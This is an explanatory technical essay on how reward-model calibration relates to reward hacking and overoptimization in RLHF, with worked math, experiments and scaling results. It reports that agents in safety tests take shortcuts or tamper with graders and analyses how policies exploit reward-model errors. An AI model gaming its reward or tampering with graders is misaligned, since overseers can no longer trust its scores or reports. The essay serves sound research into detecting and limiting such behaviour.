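# Calibration of Reward Models and Its Effect on Reward Hacking

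## Reward models, calibration and reward hacking

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, higher for better answers. Companies that build chatbots use reward models because people cannot grade every answer a language model produces in training. They collect a limited number of human judgments, train the reward model on them, and use it to grade the remaining answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the procedure in three steps: train a language model that can follow instructions, gather human preferences and train a reward model on them, then optimize the language model against the reward model's scores. The language model being optimized is called the policy, and the version from before the last step is called the reference policy.

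Reward models score outputs imperfectly, so researchers distinguish the proxy reward, the score that optimization raises, from the gold reward, the quality people want. In experiments, a stronger evaluator's score may stand in for the gold reward. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward while the gold reward stays the same or falls.

Current models vary widely in how often they show behavior of this kind. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated for 20 models, averaged over 25 scenarios. The shares ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Such tests, including the academic *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, mostly concern agents that take shortcuts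 on a task or tamper with its grader, and they give little direct evidence about learned reward models.

Calibration is an older idea, familiar from weather forecasting. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on eight of every ten days for which she announced an 80% chance of rain. Whether similarly trustworthy scores make a reward model harder to game, as one might expect, depends a good deal on what "calibrated" means. Understanding the possible meanings requires knowing where the scores come from.

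### How a reward model learns from pairs

The annotators who supply the training data usually see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. To turn these verdicts into scores, developers use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \text{sigmoid}(r(A) - r(B)) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Here $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of the two answers. The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three points gives 0.95.

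The network that produces the scores is normally a language model with one small layer added, which reads the model's internal state at the last token of the answer and outputs a single number. For each pair, the training program scores the chosen and the rejected answer and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss

$$-\log \text{sigmoid}(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected}))$$

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. If the annotator chose A, the loss is 0.31 and training pushes the parameters slightly to widen the gap. If the annotator chose B, the loss is 1.31 and the push is in the opposite direction and nearly three times as strong. Lambert notes that most developers go through the data only once, because further passes lead to overfitting.

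Only the difference between the scores enters the loss. Add 100 to both, and the probability is still 0.73 and the loss still 0.31. The added constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, since annotators never compare an answer to one prompt with an answer to another. Training therefore does not settle where zero lies, and a single score has no absolute meaning. A 3 for a limerick and a 1 for some tax advice do not show that the limerick is the better piece of work. (A real network shares its parameters across prompts, so its scores will not jump about at random, but nothing in the loss holds them in line.)

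Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds that an annotator would choose the first answer over the second. A gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% probability of choosing the first. Doubling every score leaves the order of the answers unchanged but raises that probability to 88%, and labelled pairs can show which figure is more accurate.

### Four senses of calibration

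Authors use "calibration" in at least four senses, and sometimes more loosely. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, for example, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) call a proxy "calibrated" on a dataset when they mean only that they fitted it to the data.

*Probability calibration* applies the forecasting sense of calibration to pairs of answers. A reward model is calibrated in this sense if, among the pairs where it gives one answer a probability $p$ of being preferred, annotators prefer that answer in a share $p$ of cases. If a reward model gives a probability of 0.8 for 200 pairs and annotators agree with it on 130 of them, the true share is 65% and the model is overconfident, though it may still rank answers quite well.

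*Value calibration* concerns single answers, and it requires a gold reward on the same scale. The answers that receive score $s$ should have an average gold reward of $s$. If experts give an average of 5.5 to the answers that the reward model scored at 7, the score is 1.5 points too high at that level. A gap like this can arise from plain noise. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the case in which the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise and both are normally distributed. With both averages set to zero, the expected gold reward of an answer with proxy score $s$ is

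$$s \times \frac{\text{Var(gold)}}{\text{Var(gold)} + \text{Var(noise)}}$$

If the noise varies as much as the quality does, answers that score 4 have an average quality of 2, so their value-calibrated score would be 2.

*Bias correction* means subtracting the part of a score that an irrelevant feature explains. Suppose a reward model adds 0.4 points for every extra 100 words, but the extra words don't improve the answer. A 500-word answer scores 3.0 and a 200-word answer scores 2.2. Subtracting 1.2 points for the additional 300 words lowers the longer answer's score to 1.8, so the shorter answer now ranks higher. The hard part is knowing that the extra words don't improve the answer.

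A *percentile score* replaces an answer's raw score with the fraction of the reference policy's answers to the same prompt that score lower. For example, an answer that outscores 45 of 50 answers sampled from the reference policy gets 0.90. The unknown constant doesn't affect this score, because adding the same number to every raw score for a prompt doesn't change their order. But the score is relative to the reference policy, so a bad answer can get 0.90 if all of the reference policy's answers to that prompt are bad.

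Data can refute a claim of probability calibration or value calibration. Bias correction and percentile scoring, by contrast, are operations on a score, and they can be done correctly even on a reward model that is wrong about everything else. One kind of calibration also does not guarantee the others. For example, a reward model can have perfect preference probabilities even if all its scores for some prompt are 100 points too high.

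### Measuring and repairing probabilities

The usual measure of probability calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used it on image and document classifiers. One sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins according to their confidence, compares the average confidence in each bin $B_m$ with the share of correct predictions there, and averages the gaps, with each bin weighted by its size:

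$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \left| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \right|$$

For a reward model, the confidence is the probability that it gives to the higher-scoring answer of a pair, so it runs from 0.5 to 1. Ten invented pairs in two bins show the working:

| Bin | Confidences | Average confidence | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 0.55, 0.60, 0.60, 0.65 | 0.60 | 2 of 4 (0.50) | 0.10 |
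| 0.75 to 1.00 | 0.85, 0.85, 0.90, 0.90, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.90 | 4 of 6 (0.67) | 0.23 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.23, or about 0.18. Ten pairs are far too few for a reliable estimate, since one more correct prediction in the upper bin would lower the ECE to 0.08. The estimate also depends on the choice of bins, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge. A low ECE doesn't show that a reward model is good, because a model that gives 0.5 to every pair and picks the favourite by coin toss has an expected calibration error of zero but cannot tell any two answers apart.

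Common methods for correcting calibration pass the network's output through a simple function, fitted on labelled examples held out from training, and leave the network itself unchanged.

Temperature scaling divides the reward model's output by a single number $T$, so the preference probability becomes sigmoid$((r(A) - r(B))/T)$. The value of $T$ is the one that maximizes the likelihood of the held-out labels. With $T = 2$, the preference probability for a two-point lead falls from 88% to 73%, but the order of the answers does not change.

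Platt scaling fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and outputs sigmoid$(az + b)$, where $z$ is the original output, here the score difference. If it doesn't matter which answer is labeled A, $b$ must be zero and Platt scaling reduces to temperature scaling with $a = 1/T$. A nonzero $b$ helps correct an LLM judge (a language model prompted to grade or compare answers) that tends to favor the first answer.

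Isotonic regression fits a non-decreasing step function instead of a sigmoid, minimizing the squared distance to the labels. It can therefore correct a model that is overconfident in the middle of its range and underconfident at the ends, which no single temperature can do. However, it needs more data, and it creates ties because all predictions on the same step receive the same value.

In experiments by Guo and colleagues, temperature scaling, the simplest method, worked best on images. It reduced the ECE of a 110-layer image classifier on one dataset from 16.5% to 1.3%, while isotonic regression reduced it to 5.0%. Their explanation for overconfidence also applies, at least in principle, to reward models. Once a network gets nearly all its training examples right, it can lower the logarithmic loss further by becoming more confident, and the Bradley-Terry loss is a logarithmic loss. The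 size of the error in actual reward models has to be measured. All these recalibration methods also assume that the held-out examples come from the same distribution as the cases where the model will be used, but optimizing against a score moves the answers away from that distribution.

### Two ways to optimize a score

Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ answers to a prompt from an unchanged policy, scores them with the reward model and keeps the one with the highest score. The larger $n$ is, the more the selection depends on the reward model.

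Researchers compare amounts of optimization using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy and the reference policy. This is the average, over answers sampled from the new policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's probability under the new policy and its probability under the reference policy. Identical policies have a divergence of zero. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues compute the divergence as $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 1.4 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for $n = 10$ and 5.9 nats for $n = 1{,}000$, so taking 100 times as many samples increases the divergence only about fourfold.

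Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Developers commonly add a KL penalty to keep the policy near its starting point. The objective is then

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi}\left[ r(x, y) \right] - \beta \, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

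where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer from the policy $\pi$, and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. A high $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. This objective has an exact solution, although training only approximates it:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, \exp(r(x, y)/\beta)$$

The ideal policy takes the reference policy's probabilities and tilts them towards high scores. If one answer scores two points more than another, its relative probability grows by a factor of 7 when $\beta$ is 1, and by a factor of 55 when $\beta$ is 0.5. (Readers who go to Aouad and colleagues for this formula should know that they write the weight of the penalty as $1/\beta$, so that a larger $\beta$ there means more optimization.)

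Both methods find good answers and answers that the reward model overrates. Past some point, the overrated answers can dominate. In this stage, called overoptimization, more optimization still raises the proxy reward but lowers the gold reward.

### The experiment of 2022

Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, made the first careful measurement of how gold reward changes during optimization. Cost had been the obstacle, because tracking true quality through a whole optimization run takes a very large number of human labels. They instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers. This gold model compared pairs of answers and always marked the one it scored higher. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and held back another 10,000 for validation. They then optimized a GPT-3 policy with 1.2 billion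 parameters against each proxy, once by best-of-n and once by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

The proxy reward kept rising. The gold reward rose with it for a while, reached a peak and declined.

One prompt in their appendix, the riddle of what is full of holes but still holds water, illustrates the process. A 12-million-parameter proxy selects among the policy's answers. Best-of-10 picks "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 picks an answer about a tornado and its debris, which raises the proxy score to 0.90 but lowers the gold score to −0.34. Individual prompts do not follow the average trend exactly. At $n = 30{,}000$ the winner is an answer about a pothole, and its gold score of 0.55 is higher than the sponge's. That score is also a reminder that the gold model is itself a reward model with errors.

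Averaged over many prompts, the gold reward $R$ followed two simple curves. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they are

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

for best-of-n and reinforcement learning respectively. The $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in these curves are fitted constants, and neither has anything to do with the weight of the KL penalty. In the best-of-n curve, $\alpha$ is the rate at which gold reward rises at the start and $\beta$ governs how soon the decline sets in. The curve is a parabola with its top at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. To take round numbers that are not from the paper, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ put the peak at a KL divergence of 4, which best-of-n reaches with about 150 samples, and the gold reward there is 1. Lower $\beta$ to 0.2 and the peak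 moves out to about 1,400 samples, with a gold reward of 1.25.

The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to $n = 1{,}000$. They then ran the experiment up to $n = 60{,}000$, and the curve's prediction held. The curve for reinforcement learning has a known flaw, an infinite slope at the origin, and they do not expect it to hold for very small $d$.

Larger reward models were harder to overoptimize. Both constants of the best-of-n curve changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the same $\alpha$ fit all proxy sizes, and $\beta$ shrank as the proxies grew. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Policy size had little effect on the KL divergence at which gold reward peaked, though a policy with 6 billion parameters gained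 less from the same reward model than the smaller one.

In this setting, the KL penalty kept the policy closer to its starting point, but at any given distance the gold reward was no better than without the penalty, so the effect was the same as stopping the training early. The researchers suspect that this finding is sensitive to their training settings, and they set the penalty to zero in all their other reinforcement learning experiments. They also warn against comparing methods by KL divergence, because reinforcement learning moves much further in KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain. The two methods look much more alike when plotted against the proxy score.

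Gao and colleagues calibrated their proxy reward models only after the runs, to make scores from different models comparable. The proxies had learned miscalibrated probabilities because the gold model marked a winner without indicating how close the comparison was. Gao and colleagues therefore rescaled the proxies' outputs using a validation set with graded labels, which was in effect temperature scaling, a form of probability calibration. Because the rescaling came after the runs, the experiment does not test whether a calibrated score resists optimization better.

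The models of 2022 are small by present standards, but later work has found the same general rise and fall in gold reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and used win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold reward. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these results, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the logarithm in the formula is perhaps less well supported than the rise and fall.

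Aouad and colleagues studied how the attainable gold reward depends on the amount of preference data, a question the 2022 paper had left open. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters and their proxies 0.6 to 4 billion, and they trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold reward grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which rises by only 40% over this 500-fold range. For the smallest proxy, this fit had an $R^2$ of 0.992, but the plain logarithm fit nearly as well (0.990), and slightly better once the researchers added realistic noise to the labels. They tested best-of-n and the exponential tilt given above, computing the tilt by reweighting 8,192 sampled answers per prompt, and did not train a policy. Their theory also implies that the KL divergence a developer allows should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons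 used to train the reward model, since a tighter limit forgoes improvement and a looser one risks overoptimization.

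## What recalibration can and cannot change when a score is optimized

Selecting by a noisy score leads to disappointment even if the errors average zero. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) and illustrated it with three alternatives that are all worth exactly 0. An analyst estimates each value with an unbiased, normally distributed error of standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a decision maker who picks it expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. With 30 alternatives the gap grows to about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in the essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

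The curse weakens when the alternatives differ more in true value, because the one with the highest estimate is then more often the best. With true values one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the decision maker finds the best alternative 73% of the time. At three standard deviations, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. The disappointment figures come from Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction of an error in their simulation; the original paper gave 0.22 and 0.00. The same effect inflates the top scores in public rankings of language models. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate that it adds 0.9 percentage points to the leading score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering. The median record-setting improvement on that test in 2025 was 0.8 points.

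### Best of 16, worked through

Suppose the gold rewards of a policy's answers to some prompt follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model adds independent noise with the same distribution. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 standard normal draws averages 1.77, so best-of-16 picks an answer with an expected score of 1.41 × 1.77 = 2.50. Half of the variance in the scores is noise, so the expected gold reward of that answer is half its expected score, or 1.25.

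Smith and Winkler propose replacing each estimate with the expected true value given that estimate, and choosing by the result. For a reward model this is value calibration, and in the example it means halving every score. The disappointment disappears because the choice depends only on the scores, so the winning answer's expected gold reward given the scores equals its calibrated score. Raw scores lack this property because they are right on average among answers of a given quality, while the person choosing sees only the score and needs a number that is right on average among answers with that score.

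The remedy requires knowing how much true values vary and how large the errors are. Commenters on the essay objected that the revised estimates depend on assumptions about both quantities and can hide old mistakes under new ones. This objection is partly right for one-off business decisions. But a developer with a reward model can estimate both quantities from gold labels for a sample of the policy's answers, at least for ordinary answers.

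Halving the scores makes the winner's forecast equal to its expected gold reward of 1.25, but the same answer still wins. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, distinguishes the overstatement, which is how far the winner's estimate lies above its true value, from the regret, which is how much better the truly best option would have been. Halving reduces the overstatement from 1.25 to zero. Someone who could see the gold rewards would pick an answer worth 1.77 on average, so the regret in the example is 0.52 both before and after halving.

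No method of choosing among the 16 answers can beat 1.77, and this limit rises only slowly with more samples. It never exceeds $\sqrt{2 \log n}$, which is 4.3 for 10,000 answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses this standard bound in its analysis of best-of-n sampling.

### Changes to the score that change nothing else

Recalibrating scores with an increasing function, such as halving them, does not change which answer best-of-n sampling picks. If $g$ is increasing and $r(A) > r(B)$, then $g(r(A)) > g(r(B))$, so the highest-scoring answer to a prompt stays the highest, even if $g$ differs from prompt to prompt. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling with a positive $a$ therefore cannot affect best-of-n. Isotonic regression can change the choice only by creating ties. If it gives the five best-scoring answers the same value and the program picks among them at random, any information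 in their original order is lost.

In reinforcement learning the size of the gaps matters too, so temperature scaling does have an effect, but not a new one. Dividing the score by $T$ turns the KL-penalized objective into

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{r}{T}\right] - \beta\, \text{KL} = \frac{1}{T}\left(\mathbb{E}[r] - T\beta\, \text{KL}\right)$$

The factor $1/T$ in front does not affect which policy is best, so training on the rescaled score with penalty weight $\beta$ has the same optimum as training on the raw score with weight $T\beta$. For an overconfident reward model with $T = 2$, a $\beta$ of 0.1 on the rescaled score is equivalent to a $\beta$ of 0.2 on the raw score. This may well be an improvement if the original penalty was too weak, but the developer could have achieved the same thing by raising $\beta$. The equivalence applies to the objective, and training software may still be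 sensitive to the scale of rewards, for instance if it clips them at a fixed value. Using a separate temperature for each prompt is equivalent to using a separate $\beta$ for each prompt. This changes the prompts on which the policy moves most, but still not which answer best-of-n picks.

Adding a constant $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt to every answer's score does not change the ideal policy. It changes the expected reward by the same amount for all policies. In the formula for the ideal policy, the factor $\exp(c(x)/\beta)$ multiplies the weight of every answer to the prompt and cancels when the weights are scaled to sum to one. Preference pairs leave this constant undetermined, but that is harmless here. It would matter if a developer discarded all training examples that score below a fixed threshold, because that rule compares scores across prompts.

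To change the outcome in a way that tuning $\beta$ cannot, a recalibration must therefore either transform the raw scores nonlinearly or give different scores to answers with the same raw score.

Recalibration that changes the scores but keeps their order affects training but not best-of-n. Suppose two answers score 2 and 6, with $\beta = 1$. The exponential tilt multiplies the relative probability of the higher-scoring answer by $e^4$, about 55. If gold labels show that answers scoring 6 are worth 2.5 on average and answers scoring 2 are worth 2, calibrated scores reduce that factor to $e^{0.5}$, about 1.6, so training shifts much less probability toward the higher-scoring answer. Because the order is unchanged, best-of-n still picks the answer that scored 6, and a policy trained with a small enough $\beta$ still concentrates on it.

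### The winner's curse in self-improvement loops

An experiment from 2026 shows how far honest estimates can be from better choices. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied systems in which a language model repeatedly rewrites its own instructions. In each round the model proposes $K$ rewrites, the program scores them on $n$ test items, and the best one replaces the current instruction if it scores higher. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the rewrites' true effects and $e$ that of the measurement error specific to each rewrite. If both are normally distributed and the test items are fresh, the measured gain of the best-scoring rewrite exceeds its true gain on average by

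$$(1 - h^2)\, \sigma\, \kappa_K, \qquad \sigma^2 = s^2 + e^2, \quad h^2 = \frac{s^2}{\sigma^2}$$

where $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws. Setting $s = e = 1$ and $K = 16$ gives the 1.25 of the example above. For a case closer to the experiment, take four rewrites ($\kappa_4 = 1.03$), true effects that vary by 3 percentage points, and errors of 5.6 points with 16 test items. The formula gives an overstatement of 5.1 points. With 256 items the error shrinks to 1.4 points and the overstatement to 0.6.

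The main study was pre-registered and used small Qwen2.5 models, with 600 held-out items to measure true accuracy. When the loops reused the same 16 items throughout, the final instruction's score on them exceeded its held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points. With 256 items, the excess was 1 to 5 points. The formula covers only the first round, before any reuse. For instructions adopted in that round with 16 items, a version extended to account for the acceptance rule predicted an average overstatement of 9.0 points, and Hu and Tang observed 9.1. Agreement was closer on average than on individual tasks. On one task, the predicted overstatement was 7.0 points and the observed overstatement was 12.9.

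Hu and Tang also tried a calibrated acceptance rule, which shrinks each measured gain and adopts a rewrite only if the expected true gain is positive. Such rules helped in isolated decisions on fresh items, mostly by accepting less often. Over whole runs with 16 items, the calibrated rule ended 2.1 points (standard error 1.1) below the simple rule of keeping whatever scored higher. This is weak evidence of harm and no evidence of benefit. Shrinking all measured gains in a round by the same factor cannot change which rewrite ranks first, so the calibrated rule could only decide whether to accept that rewrite.

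Better measurement improved the choices on a question-classification dataset, where going from 16 to 256 test items raised the smallest model's held-out gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points. It made no detectable difference on grade-school mathematics. The errors here came from having few test items, and a developer can add more. A reward model's errors are harder to reduce, because grading the same answer again with the same model repeats the error.

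### When some scores are noisier than others

Calibration can change the choice itself if the size of the error differs between answers. Keep the gold rewards at mean 0 and variance 1. One answer scores 3, but for answers of its kind the noise has a variance of 4. Another scores 2 with a noise variance of 0.25. Their expected gold rewards are

$$3 \times \frac{1}{1 + 4} = 0.6 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2 \times \frac{1}{1 + 0.25} = 1.6$$

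The first answer has a higher raw score than the second but a lower calibrated score. No function of the raw score alone could reverse their order without also reversing pairs in which both scores are equally reliable.

A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* described ten boxes of gold coins, each labeled with its number of coins plus noise, the difference between two dice rolls. For one box the dice have a single side, so its label of 50 is exact. The other nine use 20-sided dice and have labels from 36 to 60, but each holds 45 coins. Choosing the box with the highest label therefore yields fewer coins than choosing the one marked 50. The labels are enough to work this out roughly without opening the boxes. The nine noisy labels have a variance of 71.5, and the dice alone produce a variance of 66.5, so nearly all of the variation is noise. Shrinking these labels accordingly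 towards their average of 48.6 puts the box marked 60 at about 49, just below the exact 50.

*SAGE* (2026), a study of automatic prompt optimization, applies the same shrinkage to the measured gains of prompt variants, with less shrinkage for gains measured more precisely. The true gains had an estimated standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points around a mean of 1.0, and the typical measurement error was 3.1 points. At that level of error, shrinkage reduces a measured gain's distance from the mean to 28% of its original size, so a measured gain of 8 points becomes an expected gain of about 3.

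Shrinkage of this kind needs an error estimate for each answer, which a standard reward model does not supply.

### Rare answers with top scores

A reward model can pass every ordinary test of calibration and still fail under optimization. For example, a grader that gives each answer a probability of being correct could be perfectly calibrated except on one answer in 10,000, which is worthless but gets the highest score of all. Each bad prediction is off by at most 1, so together they add at most 0.0001 to the expected calibration error, which is too little for anyone to notice. In a test on random pairs, the limit is 0.0002, since either answer may be the bad one.

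Best-of-16 picks a worthless answer about once in 600 prompts, which may be tolerable. Best-of-1,000 picks one 9.5% of the time, and best-of-10,000 does so with probability $1 - 0.9999^{10{,}000}$, or 63%. Reinforcement learning can also make the worthless answer common. If it scores 5 points higher than all other answers, which have equal scores, the ideal policy produces it 1.5% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 69% of the time with $\beta = 0.5$.

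Recalibration could in principle repair this. Best-of-n and the exponential tilt both select by score alone, so among answers to one prompt that share a score, the relative probabilities stay as they were under the reference policy, and so does the average gold reward. A perfect value calibration for that prompt would therefore remain valid however hard one optimized. Such a calibration is hard to fit because the top scores were rare in the calibration data. A sample of 5,000 answers has a 61% chance of containing none of the worthless ones. Real training also departs from the ideal tilt, and a calibration fitted on many prompts at once can fail when optimization changes the mix of prompts at each score.

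### Heavy-tailed errors

In the best-of-16 example the gold reward never goes down. More samples bring more disappointment, but also better answers. Whether this holds in general depends on how the reward model's largest errors are distributed, a question that Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, take up. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.) They write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, the gold reward plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential:

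$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx}\, P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for all } t > 0$$

The normal distribution is light-tailed. The lognormal distribution and all power laws are heavy-tailed.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, some policy has an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. For example, suppose the chance of a score above $t$ is $1/t^3$. A policy that raises the chance of scoring above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred gains more than 10 points on average, at a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. A policy that scores above a million with a chance of one in 100,000 achieves the same gain at 0.0003 nats. If scores were standard normal, scoring above 1,000 in 1% of cases would require a KL divergence of about 5,000 nats.

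If the gold reward is light-tailed, such small divergences can barely change it. The policy's proxy reward becomes very large while its gold reward stays close to that of the reference policy, and the KL penalty does not prevent this. This result does not require the error to be independent of quality, but it shows only that such policies exist. Training may not find them, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both grow, possibly along with the gold reward.

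Another of their theorems bears directly on calibration. It concerns selecting answers whose score exceeds a threshold $t$. It assumes that the error is independent of quality, that the error's distribution is subexponential (a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed), and that the tail of the gold reward is lighter by more than a factor of $t$. Under these assumptions, as $t$ rises, the average gold reward of the selected answers approaches the average over all answers, because very high scores are almost entirely due to error.

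The expected gold reward at a given score must therefore fall over some range of scores. If it never fell as the score rose, the average gold reward above a threshold would never fall as the threshold rose, and that average could return to its starting value only if the score were uninformative. The table gives the expected gold reward when quality is standard normal and the noise is either standard normal or heavy-tailed (Student's t with three degrees of freedom).

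| Score | Expected gold reward, normal noise | Expected gold reward, heavy-tailed noise |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.20 |

With heavy-tailed noise, an answer that scores 3 has a higher expected true reward than one that scores 10. Isotonic regression cannot represent this because it fits a function that never decreases. At best, it follows the rise up to some point near 3 and assigns a single value to all higher scores. This still helps in reinforcement learning because it removes the incentive to chase extreme scores. Kwa and colleagues note that any bounded reward prevents the runaway they describe, though bounding has a drawback when the true reward is heavy-tailed too. For example, a trading agent with clipped rewards would ignore huge gains and losses. In best-of-n sampling, assigning the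 same value to all high scores means choosing at random among answers worth 1.00 and answers worth 0.20. Only a map that decreases at high scores could avoid choosing the worse answers, and fitting one takes gold labels for scores that hardly ever occur.

Independent light-tailed errors do less harm. The exponential tilt then splits into two factors, $\exp(V/\beta)$ for the gold reward and $\exp(X/\beta)$ for the error, so weakening the penalty raises the gold reward as if there were no error, and the error only adds to the KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues show that in this case the gold reward grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero, provided it has no upper bound.

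They also tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores were roughly normally distributed on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. On 30,000 strings of random tokens, the result was ambiguous. A search for high-scoring token sequences found none worth exploiting. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would gain about 0.03 points at a KL divergence of 13 nats. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't guarantee them, and the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences.

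If errors in reward models are light-tailed, heavy tails can't explain the decline in gold reward that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect instead that the independence assumption fails. In their example, gold rewards are standard normal, and the reward model scores every answer perfectly except mediocre ones, those with a gold reward between −1 and 1. It adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 to their scores. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. Yet about one answer in 800 is mediocre but scores above 6, while only one in a billion has a gold reward above 6. The expected gold reward is about 0.9 at a score of 2 and 0.3 at a score of 4, so here too it falls as the score rises. (Kwa and colleagues give its limit under ever stricter selection as 0. It should be 1, because noise most easily lifts answers near the upper edge of the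 mediocre range over a high threshold, but in either case quality stops improving.) They leave open why real reward models would make their largest errors on poor answers, but raise the possibility that optimizing for the error activates features of the reward model that are themselves undesirable.

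## How well calibrated reward models are, and how this changes on new answers

The calculations so far assume a distribution for the reward model's errors. Researchers have mostly tested real reward models more narrowly, by checking whether their preference probabilities match human choices on pairs of answers held out from training. The match is sometimes very good, but it tends to get worse, and harder to interpret, when the answers differ from those in the training data.

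### Two early calibration curves

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports how well calibrated Anthropic's reward models were. The models had 13 million to 52 billion parameters and were trained on crowdworkers' comparisons of two chatbot answers. The workers marked the more helpful answer in ordinary conversations and the more harmful one in conversations meant to provoke bad behavior. The researchers then plotted how often a model ranked held-out pairs correctly against the gap between the two scores. For models trained only on the helpfulness data, accuracy very closely matched what the Bradley-Terry formula predicts from that gap. Models trained on both kinds of data were slightly underconfident, meaning that the crowdworkers agreed with them a little more often than the formula predicts.

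Calibration mattered to Bai and colleagues because they were about to use the score as a training reward. If a one-point lead means a 73% chance of being preferred, then a policy whose answers score one point above those of the reference policy should win about 73% of comparisons, and a developer can read the expected human verdict off the reward. They attached two conditions to this. The people who use the model must resemble the crowdworkers, and the scores must stay within the range that the calibration study covered. The first condition is not trivial, since Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of pairs. Reinforcement learning strains the second. (Bai and colleagues also concede that there is no good reason to use the raw score as the reward, calibrated or not, and suggest that punishing bad answers more heavily might work better.)

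These reward models were confidently wrong on a hand-written test pair about how US presidential elections work. In one answer, the responder admits not knowing and suggests a web search. The other is a fluent explanation with errors, such as a winning threshold of 250 electors. The reward models scored the second answer much higher. Bai and colleagues suspect this happened because the reward models had been trained only on answers written by language models.

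The reward models' accuracy also fell as the researchers raised the minimum score that both answers in a pair had to reach. They name three causes: good answers are harder to tell apart, the training data contain few of them, and two high-scoring answers usually have similar scores. The last of these would reduce accuracy even in a perfectly calibrated model, so the decline alone doesn't prove miscalibration. The final reward model correctly ranked 74% of pairs of answers from the original language model, 70% of pairs from best-of-n sampling and 67% of pairs from policies trained by reinforcement learning.

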